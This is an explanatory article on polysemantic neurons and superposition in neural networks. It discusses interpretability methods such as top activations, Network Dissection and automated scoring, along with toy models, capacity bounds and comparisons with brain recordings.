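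Both methods show only what excites a unit most. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the whole range of one unit in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated the unit to different degrees. Over 90 per cent of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump. Photographs of his associates, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly, while pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags pushed its activation below zero. This resembles the V4 cells that one feature excites and another suppresses, although the unit's negative values exist only before the ReLU.

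A fourth method is to remove the unit by setting its activation to zero and see how the network's output changes. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did this for every unit of the image classifier ResNet-50, using the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They defined a unit's impact on an image as the average of the resulting changes in accuracy and in loss, the measure of error that training minimises. They then calculated how much of the total impact came from the images that activated the unit most:

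| Most activating images included | Average share of the unit's total impact |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

The top 15 images had almost nine times the impact of an average image, but together they accounted for very little of what the unit does. Some of the impact at low activations may come from the test itself, because zero can be an unusual value for a unit that is usually slightly active.

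Several tests together are much more convincing than any one alone. Olah and colleagues ran seven on a family of curve-detecting units in InceptionV1. Tests with photographs, synthesised images, drawn curves and rotated pictures all indicated that the units respond to curves. The researchers also worked out how the units detect curves from their incoming weights, and checked that later units used the output to detect shapes such as circles. Finally, they set the weights by hand and got units that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledge that even all this evidence doesn't rule out that the units also respond to a second, rare stimulus.

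### How a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic

Unit 136 in the last group of layers in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but Oikarinen and Weng found that it also responds, at lower activations, to dog-like animals. Suppose 500 snow scenes in a collection produce activations between 8 and 12 in such a unit, and 5,000 pictures of dogs produce activations between 3 and 6. The top 15 images, and even the top 500, would then show only snow, although the unit responds to ten times as many pictures of dogs. Lists of a V4 neuron's top 15 photographs could miss a weaker second preference in the same way.

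Some units respond to related features at both high and low activations. Unit 140 in the same group of layers responds to different types of birds at different activation levels, so Oikarinen and Weng describe it as mostly monosemantic.

A neuron that responds to several features can also seem to respond to only one if it is tested on a narrow set of inputs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, these sentences showed a clear pattern within each collection of text, but the pattern differed between collections. The top sentences from questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

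The researchers labelled the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, without knowing which they were looking at. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, 82 per cent of those from random directions and only 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text.

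The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied were entries of BERT's final-layer output vector. Features have little reason to line up with the axes there, as in the residual stream, so it is less surprising that random directions did as well as neurons. The result is a strong reason to be cautious about top activations, but it is only weak evidence about neurons that have their own nonlinear function.

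### Examples from image and language models

The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 is one of many that respond to unrelated features. Black and colleagues show a unit in a later version of the same network that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. Olah and colleagues also traced how InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs after first separating them. One layer contains a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no separate car detector. Instead, several units that mainly detect dogs also carry the car feature.

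CLIP's units are more abstract. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI compares it to a human concept cell that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Another unit responds to the television show *Friends* and to Jennifer Aniston. But CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of units rather than a unit for each person. OpenAI also found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP can often recognise photographs taken there.

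In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 units from the final convolutional layer of one CLIP model. They judged 76 per cent to be interpretable and 18 per cent to be polysemantic with facets that people could understand, and they could not make sense of the other 6 per cent. With such a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64 to 88 per cent.

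The figure also depends on counting several related things as a single meaning. A unit for Barack Obama also fires for Michelle Obama, and one for mornings also fires for breakfast, just as the human cell fired for both Aniston and her co-star. Goh and colleagues compare these units to topics rather than single concepts.

One test of whether two stimuli belong together is whether the network uses them in the same way. CLIP's finance unit responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". OpenAI found that writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. This suggests that later parts of the network use both stimuli as evidence of the same thing, although the text could also have acted through other units.

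A different test makes CLIP's neurons look more mixed. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* measures what each neuron contributes to the output through later parts of the network and describes that contribution in words. The descriptions often combine unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. Each neuron's contribution was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images, whereas in a study of ResNet-50, the most activating 2 per cent of images accounted for only a tenth of a typical unit's impact. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different networks and measured different kinds of effect.

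Some of the strangest mixtures of features that single neurons respond to are in language models. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Black and colleagues found a neuron in GPT2-Medium, an early language model, that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. A 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, cited in the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model. Two patterns can be closely related, so this average is not a count of unrelated features.

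A description that fits a neuron's top activations may also fail to explain what the neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested such descriptions by intervening on the neurons and concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects in language models.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) used a test that could be applied to every unit, not just hand-picked examples. The test compared units with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the images had labels for individual pixels, so a program could check where in an image a concept appeared.

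For each unit, Network Dissection marks the places in all the images where the activation is in its top 0.5 per cent. It then measures how well these regions match the regions labelled with each concept:

IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

The score, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, Network Dissection keeps only the one with the highest score.

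This makes the method poorly suited to finding polysemantic units. If a unit passes the threshold for both "cat" and "car", the method keeps only one label. The low threshold also hides other mixtures. Suppose a unit's strongest responses cover 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 2,500, and they share 150. The score is 150 ÷ 3,350, or about 0.045, so the unit counts as a detector even though 85 per cent of the area of its strongest responses lies outside the concept. The method can also reject a unit with a clear meaning if that meaning isn't among the 1,197 concepts.

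People accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the program's labels.

Network Dissection is more useful for comparing one set of axes with another. When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of 256 AlexNet units, as in the cat-and-car example, the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80 per cent. After they retrained the later layers, the network was nearly as accurate with the rotated units (51.7 per cent) as with the originals (51.9 per cent). AlexNet's own units therefore match human concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures of them do. Higgins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about face cells by replacing recorded neurons with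 weighted sums of them.

The choice of a 0.5 per cent cutoff can also affect the result. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into several ranges and labelled each range with a short logical formula of concepts, and the labels differed between ranges. They warn that a layer can look uninterpretable at its highest activations and interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse.

### Scoring 70 million units

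Another approach drops the list of concepts and tests whether people can predict what a unit will do. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least, then chooses which of two new images activates it strongly. Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people, who judged 767 units in nine models.

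Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program whose ratings of how similar two images look are tuned to human judgements. For a new image q, let s(q, E⁺) be its average similarity to the strongly activating examples and s(q, E⁻) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The program calculates

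Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

for both new images. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where q⁺ is the strongly activating image and q⁻ the weakly activating one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 if both images match the examples equally well. The researchers set the constant α using 5 per cent of the units that people had judged. The average of p over 20 pairs of new images is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

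The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with those from human participants, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human answers. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to pick the units it predicted would be easiest and hardest in two networks. New participants did best on the easy units, worst on the hard ones, and in between on randomly chosen units.

The researchers scored how easy it was to interpret more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and much of the difference came from a minority of units with scores near chance. The easiest model to interpret, by average score, was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which contains the best-known polysemantic neuron.

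Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. During training, a ResNet-50's average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, a lower score may reflect subtler features rather than more mixing of unrelated ones.

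A high score doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic either. If a unit's nine strongly activating examples are five cats and four cars, and its nine weakly activating examples are landscapes, people can easily guess that a new picture of a car will activate it more than a new landscape. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. The main results also use only the most extreme images, so they could miss the dogs that activate unit 136.

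### Differences that may come from the method

Brain researchers can run versions of some of these tests, but with much less control:

| | Artificial network | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated inputs | Same activation every time | Spike counts vary between trials |
| Units covered | Every unit in a network | Usually hundreds of cells in an area |
| Inputs | Millions of images or sentences | From fewer than 100 pictures for a concept cell to 15,000 per session in monkeys |
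| Interventions | Change any activation or weight | None of the studies described above silenced the cells they recorded |

A human concept cell could look more selective than a unit in CLIP simply because it was tested on fewer images. If the cell also responded to a second feature that appears in one image in 1,000, a test with 80 pictures would probably miss it, while a million images would include about 1,000 examples. A digital twin narrows this gap, but only for cells whose responses it can predict.

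How studies define a response could produce the opposite difference. Studies of the prefrontal cortex often count a cell as mixed if each of two variables has a statistically significant effect, however small, while studies of artificial units often examine only the strongest activations. CLIP's Trump unit would look highly selective in a list of the images that activate it most, but an experimenter who varied the person pictured and the presence of a rainbow flag might well class it as mixed.

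Researchers can easily miss suppression in both brains and artificial networks. Reading a unit's activation only after the ReLU hides what pushes it below zero, and the hippocampal study did not count drops in activity.

The choice of units also matters, because published examples of polysemantic units are hand-picked, much as concept cells are picked in a screening session. The 76 per cent of sampled CLIP units that were interpretable can't be compared directly with the minority of human temporal-lobe units that responded to at least one picture. In CLIP, researchers with access to a huge set of images counted the units they could make sense of, whereas in the temporal lobe they counted the units that responded to a small set.

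Using the same measure for both systems removes some of these differences. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scored each neuron by the average similarity of the five images that excited it most. This requires only a ranking of images, so it also works for recorded cells. Unlike the Machine Interpretability Score, this index falls if the top images are a mixture of cats and cars. But it leaves out weaker responses, and its similarity measure agreed only moderately with human choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure's best result was 0.71, in the early layers of a ResNet-50.

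## Why would a network give several features to the same neurons?

A network may have more features to represent than it has neurons. A general image model could benefit from a feature for every species of plant and animal and every manufactured object. Elhage and colleagues point out that large language models can give facts about people who are only slightly famous, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons. With one neuron per feature, a network would have to leave out most of these features. Superposition lets it represent many of them, but they interfere with each other somewhat.

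A shortage of neurons is the explanation with the most developed mathematics, because one can calculate when the benefits of sharing neurons outweigh the drawbacks. But networks with neurons to spare can also develop mixed neurons, so a shortage doesn't explain every case.

### Three features on two neurons

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, and gives the features directions 120 degrees apart:

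cat = (1, 0), car = (−1/2, √3/2), dog = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The entries are changes from a resting level, as in the rotated cat-and-car example. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activity and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the first entries together, multiplying the second entries together, and adding the results. An image with only a cat produces the activity (1, 0), and the dot products are 1 for cat, −0.5 for car and −0.5 for dog. The car and dog values are interference, but because they are negative, a ReLU sets them to zero and the readout is exactly right.

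| Image shows | Activity | Dot products (cat, car, dog) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a cat and a car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. With all three active, the directions cancel and the activity is the same as for an empty image. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could then distinguish the two images.

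Sharing neurons does more harm when features are active together more often. If each of three features is active independently with probability 0.05, two or more are active together on 1 − 0.95³ − 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² of inputs, or about 0.7 per cent. If the probability is 0.5, this happens on half of all inputs.

The alternative is to give cat and car a neuron each, drop the dog, and always guess the dog's average value. If an active feature always has strength 1 and is active with probability p, dropping the dog gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). The errors in the table add up to 1.5p²(1 + p) for the triangle. When p is 0.05, the triangle's error is 0.004 and the error from dropping the dog is 0.048, about twelve times as large. When p is 0.5, the triangle is worse, at 0.56 against 0.25. The two errors are equal when p is one third, and the triangle is better below that.

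The ReLU is essential to this saving. Shi and colleagues analyse a smaller case in which one feature raises a neuron's activity and another lowers it. With p at 0.05, a ReLU readout explains about 95 per cent of the variation in each feature. The best linear readout explains only half, however rare the features are, because it can't discard the negative false signals. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that the fully linear version of their model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

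The network can still hold the full information about a cat and a car when their readout is 0.5. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point. But if at most two of the three colours can be present, every point corresponds to only one mixture. A decoder that used this rule could recover the cat and the car at full strength, which a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't do.

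### What small trained networks do

The triangle is an arrangement chosen by hand. To see whether training finds such arrangements by itself, Elhage and colleagues built toy models with invented features. On each input, every feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, to get a pattern h of only M numbers. From h it tries to reconstruct all N strengths:

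f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here f̂ᵢ is the reconstructed strength of feature i. Each direction w serves both to write the feature into h and to read it out again. The bias b is a constant, and a negative bias can cut off small false signals, although it also shrinks the true ones. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the researchers set. They varied the importance and sparsity of the features, the numbers N and M, and whether features tended to occur together.

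In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of decreasing importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

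A network can switch abruptly from dropping a feature to storing it alongside another. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network that had one dimension for two features. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the share of inputs on which the features were active from 100 per cent down to 1 per cent. Depending on the setting, the network dropped the second feature, dropped the first, or stored both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. Each arrangement has its own loss, and the best arrangement changes where two of these losses cross.

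In a comment published with the study, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of the model without biases. He found that some of the transitions are gradual. He also found an arrangement that the original analysis had missed, in which both features point the same way with a weight of about 0.71, which amounts to storing their sum. This happens when both features are important and often active.

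The polygons appeared most clearly when all features were equally important and equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² ÷ Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so for the triangle D is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds, as one would expect when three features share two dimensions. In the trained networks the values clustered at a few fractions:

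| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A large layer could contain many of these small groups at right angles to one another, so that features would interfere only with others in their own group. The groups' shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how charges that repel each other spread out over a sphere.

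Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was partly peculiar to their model, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues whose quadratic objective favours one large group of overlapping features over many small polygons. In that model, sharing neurons can help only if a feature's kurtosis, E[f⁴] ÷ E[f²]², is above 3. Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. Suppose a feature is active with probability p and is 0 otherwise. If it is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when active, its kurtosis is 1/p, so the threshold is again p = 1/3, though the calculation is different.

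Which features share a dimension depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that, where there was room, a network gave perpendicular directions to features that always appeared together. It tended to give opposite directions to features that never appeared together, which works because the ReLU removes the interference between opposites unless both are active. When there was too little room, the network placed features that appeared together side by side or merged them into one. If real networks behave the same way, a neuron should be more likely to combine features that seldom appear in the same photograph.

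Packing features together also made the toy networks easier to fool. Elhage and colleagues added small, deliberately chosen changes to the inputs, and the resulting damage more than tripled as superposition formed. An attacker can slightly activate many features that all push the same readout in the same direction.

### Which features keep a neuron to themselves

Like the residual stream, the compressed layer h in this model has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version that applied a ReLU to each entry of h, which made the entries neurons in the strict sense. This version had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was three quarters as important as the one before. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

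| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Features on the other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20–50% | 3 | 3 on 2 neurons |
| 15% | 2 | 5 on 3 neurons |
| 12% | 1 | 6 on 4 neurons |
| 5–8% | 0 | 8 on 5 neurons |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 on 5 neurons, with a pair of neurons for each feature |

The most important features kept their own neurons longest, because the loss weights errors in them more heavily. A feature's frequency also affected the arrangement. When the researchers made one of five features arranged in a pentagon more common than the rest, the other four moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and rearranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

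Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can therefore exist in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1 and CLIP. A weakness of the model is that copying features doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, and the network bypasses it whenever possible, for instance by raising every bias until all the neurons respond linearly.

### Room for many nearly perpendicular directions

In the triangle, the dot product of any two directions is −0.5, which is a large overlap. In a layer with more neurons, directions can overlap far less. Suppose we choose directions at random by making each entry either 1/√M or −1/√M, where M is the number of neurons. The dot product of two such directions is the average of M random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is 1/√M, or about 0.03 for 1,000 neurons.

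Large overlaps are very unlikely. The probability that the dot product of two random directions is larger than ε, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−Mε²/2). A set of N directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so we can expect less than one pair to break the limit as long as

N < e^(Mε²/4)

With a limit of 0.2, this allows about 22,000 directions for 1,000 neurons and about 485 million for 2,000 neurons. The number of exactly perpendicular directions only doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000.

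Overlaps can't be made arbitrarily small once features outnumber neurons. Among N directions of equal length in a space of M neurons, at least one pair has an overlap of at least √((N − M) ÷ (M(N − 1))), a result known as the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane, the bound is exactly 0.5, so no arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap than the triangle. When N is much larger than M, the bound is close to 1/√M.

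Even small overlaps between features add up. If 100 features with random directions are active at strength 1 in a layer of 1,000 neurons, the total interference in any one readout is typically about √(100/1,000), or 0.32, which a suitable threshold can often remove. In the worst case, however, 100 overlaps of 0.2 could all have the same sign and add up to 20. The number of features a network can use therefore depends on how many are active at once and how the network reads them, as well as on how many nearly perpendicular directions are available.

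### How many features a layer can hold

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering a sparse list of numbers from a small number of measurements. Klindt and colleagues apply its standard estimate to networks. If N features exist and at most K are active on any one input, recovery is possible when the number of neurons M satisfies

M > C × K log(N/K)

where C is a constant. With a million features, 100 of them active, K ln(N/K) is about 921 before the constant. If the network has ten times as many features, the figure rises only to 1,151, but if twice as many are active it rises to 1,703. Merely stating which K of the N features are active takes roughly K log₂(N/K) bits, which has the same form, although a neuron's activation isn't a bit.

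Elhage and colleagues point out that this estimate doesn't allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of neurons if every new feature is as common as the old ones, because K then grows along with N. If each feature is active on one input in 10,000, then 100 of a million features are active at a time, or 1,000 of ten million. At that rate, the estimate allows about 1,086 features per neuron in a layer of any size, ignoring the constant factor.

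The estimate also assumes a decoder that is given all the feature directions and solves an optimisation problem for each input. The next layer of a network can only compute a weighted sum and apply a simple nonlinear function. Several mathematical results from 2026 give the capacity under these restrictions.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if one linear map must read every combination of K active features to within a fixed error, the number of neurons has to grow almost in proportion to K². The lower bound has the form (K²/log K) × log(N/K), which for the same million features is 20,000 before the constant, compared with 921. That figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem covers cases where K is no more than a constant multiple of log N. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the readout doesn't raise the capacity much. But the required number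 of neurons still grows only with the logarithm of N, so exponentially many features can fit as long as few are active.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed the toy model's readout, ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ), for features that are either present or absent. They counted the readout as correct if it was positive for exactly the features that were present. They proved that, with well-spread directions, it is correct for every combination of up to about √M active features. If the active features are random, it is almost always correct for up to about M/log N of them, which is far more in a wide layer.

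Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features on 25 neurons, where every pair of feature directions has an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. With three features active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for a present one, so a threshold between the two always separates them. With four active, the readout can be 4/7 for both, so a threshold can fail. They also show an input with six active features that the readout still handles correctly, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

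*The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a formula for the number of features in large networks where M is much greater than K log K. The number is exponential in M/K, and both the definition of an error and the presence of a bias change the constant in the exponent. If a layer could hold a million features under one definition of an error, a stricter definition that halved the constant would reduce the number to a thousand.

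### Computing with features takes more room than storing them

Besides preserving features, a useful layer must compute new ones, such as "cat and car in the same picture", from features already in superposition.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features with only 40 neurons. The absolute value of f is ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), so without sharing, each feature needs two neurons and 40 neurons could serve only 20 features. When features were active on 30 per cent of inputs or more, each neuron served a single feature. At 1 per cent, some neurons served one feature and others served many. At 0.1 per cent, all were highly polysemantic.

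Some neurons in these networks weighted their features unequally. Ignoring signs, one feature entered a neuron with weight 2 and left with weight 1/2, while another entered with 1/2 and left with 2. Each feature comes out at the right strength, since 2 × 1/2 is 1. But the first feature adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the second one's output, while the second adds only 1/4 to the first one's. A separate neuron suppressed the second output whenever the first feature would have activated it. A neuron with unequal weights responds strongly to one feature and weakly to another, like the ResNet-50 unit for snow and dogs, although nobody has shown that that unit's mixture arises this way.

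Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) that there is a limit on how many new features a network can compute this way. Suppose a network must be able to compute any list of n new features, each of which is active when two particular inputs are both active. The list can be ordered in n! ways, so specifying one order takes about n log n bits, which the network's weights must hold. A layer that connects M neurons to M others has M² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, n can't exceed roughly M²/log M. By contrast, the number of features the neurons can store can grow exponentially with M.

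The limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any list in the family, and a smaller network may be enough for a particular list. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes every pairwise combination of features at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are active. To detect whether a cat and a car are both present, the next layer averages all the neurons that receive both features. Other pairs sometimes activate the same neurons, but this rarely changes the average much if few features are active.

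Errors build up across many such layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two remedies. Hänni and colleagues add an error-correcting layer after each computing layer, which lets the network imitate a circuit about M^1.5 units wide. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage, which allows a width close to M².

*The Ball and the Box* reports that, under certain conditions, reading a combination of features directly takes no more capacity than reading the features themselves. This result concerns how many features can share a given number of neurons while their combinations remain readable. It doesn't conflict with the finding that computing takes more resources, because Adler and Shavit count the information needed to choose which combinations to compute.

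All these designs show what a network could do if someone set its weights by hand, but it is harder to establish whether training finds them. Shi and colleagues describe a disputed case in which Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the task had accidentally mixed the features. When they removed the mixing, the network no longer beat the baseline.

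*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) revisits the task without the mixing. Under the usual squared error, the network still handled half the features and dropped the others. When training penalised the fourth power of the error instead, the network shared its neurons among features. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. The higher power increases the penalty for one large error relative to several small ones. For example, an error of 1 on one feature gives a lower total loss than errors of 0.8 on two features if we add up squares (1 against 1.28), but a higher one if we add up fourth powers (1 against 0.82).

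The experimenters also moved the activity pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another, and in every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature. This is good evidence that the network uses the shared code, but it comes from a small network with an unusual loss.

### Doubtful assumptions

The toy model makes several assumptions that may not hold in real networks. One is the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states formally as the claim that a network's activity is always a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary, with non-negative strengths. Under suitable conditions, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input perfectly must use twice as many directions for some inputs. So if the assumption holds, the features are more than a convenient description.

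Some features don't fit this format. Shi and colleagues cite work on language models in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in a two-dimensional space. Swapping these circular patterns between inputs changed the models' answers, so the models use them. Each circle could still consist of several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed together.

In the basic toy model, features are also independent and equally sparse. Real features are correlated. For example, a photograph that shows whiskers usually shows fur too. In toy models with correlated features, overlap between directions can help, because one active feature is evidence for another. Related features then form clusters and rings, and the nearly perpendicular directions of the simple theory are no longer the best arrangement.

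A more basic difference is that the toy model is trained to reconstruct every feature, while a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text and doesn't need to recover any feature's exact strength. Nobody knows how common or important a language model's features are, and in the toy model these two properties largely determine whether superposition occurs.

The evidence from large networks is consistent with the theory but indirect. Elhage and colleagues note that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more complex and probably rarer. Shi and colleagues describe a more quantitative test by Liu and colleagues (2025). If many features point in roughly random directions in M dimensions, their average squared overlap is 1/M, so the loss due to interference should fall in proportion to 1/M as networks get wider. In a set of language models,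 the loss fell as M to the power −0.91 (±0.04). But Liu and colleagues treated each word or word fragment as one feature and examined only the final layer, so their result doesn't show how many features the intermediate layers hold.

Mixture-of-experts models would allow a cleaner test of the theory. These models run only some blocks of neurons on each input, so a neuron for a rare feature uses little computation when the feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. In a 2026 survey of the field, Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

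## What else makes neurons mix features, and what keeps them pure?

A network can develop mixed neurons even if it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Training may not favor putting each feature on a separate neuron, or two features may end up on the same neuron by chance. Some calculations also need neurons that respond to combinations of features. But firing rates can't drop below zero and spikes use energy, and these constraints can push features onto separate neurons.

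### When any set of axes will do

The next layer can undo a rotation like that of the cats and cars, so the network performs equally well with mixed or pure neurons, and training favors neither. In a plane, only rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees leave each feature on a single neuron, so a network that starts from random weights will almost certainly settle at some other angle. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this misalignment as a separate cause of polysemanticity, because each neuron receives some input when either feature is present.

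In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved a more general version for networks that classify inputs. Under their assumptions, a network with enough neurons does best by representing the relevant features linearly, but the classification loss does not determine which mixture of features each neuron carries. They also trained small networks with five features and five neurons. When the neurons were linear, weighted sums of their outputs recovered the features almost perfectly, but the individual neurons still mixed features.

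In large artificial networks, this cause should matter most in places without a privileged basis, such as the residual stream. It would explain why random directions in BERT's output vector looked as meaningful as its neurons. AlexNet's units, by contrast, matched human concepts. The ReLU probably explains why its features lay close to the axes. Accuracy can't be the reason, because the network was nearly as accurate with rotated units.

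Arbitrary rotation is a less likely explanation in brains, at least for face cells, because individual cells matched single facial properties much better than weighted sums of the cells' responses did.

### Two features on one neuron by accident

Mixed neurons can also form by chance during training, even where the axes matter. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity and show it in a toy model similar to Elhage and colleagues', but with at least as many neurons as features. Each input contained one feature, and training penalised the sum of the absolute activations, which favours using few neurons.

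At the start, every feature has small random weights on all the neurons. If W is the list of one feature's weights, and we ignore interference from other features, a positive weight w changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − |W|²)w − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Reconstructing the feature makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Suppose a feature's weights on three neurons are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and λ is 0.13. Then |W|² is 0.35, so weights above 0.13 ÷ 0.65 = 0.2 grow and smaller ones shrink. If the largest weight reaches 0.8 while the next is still about 0.3, the threshold rises to about 0.48 and the second weight starts to shrink too. Eventually one neuron carries the whole feature, usually the neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

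Two features can have the same winning neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes one off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron's activation rises for one feature (say, dogs) and falls for the other (aeroplanes). The ReLU at the output removes the false signals, so nothing pushes the features apart.

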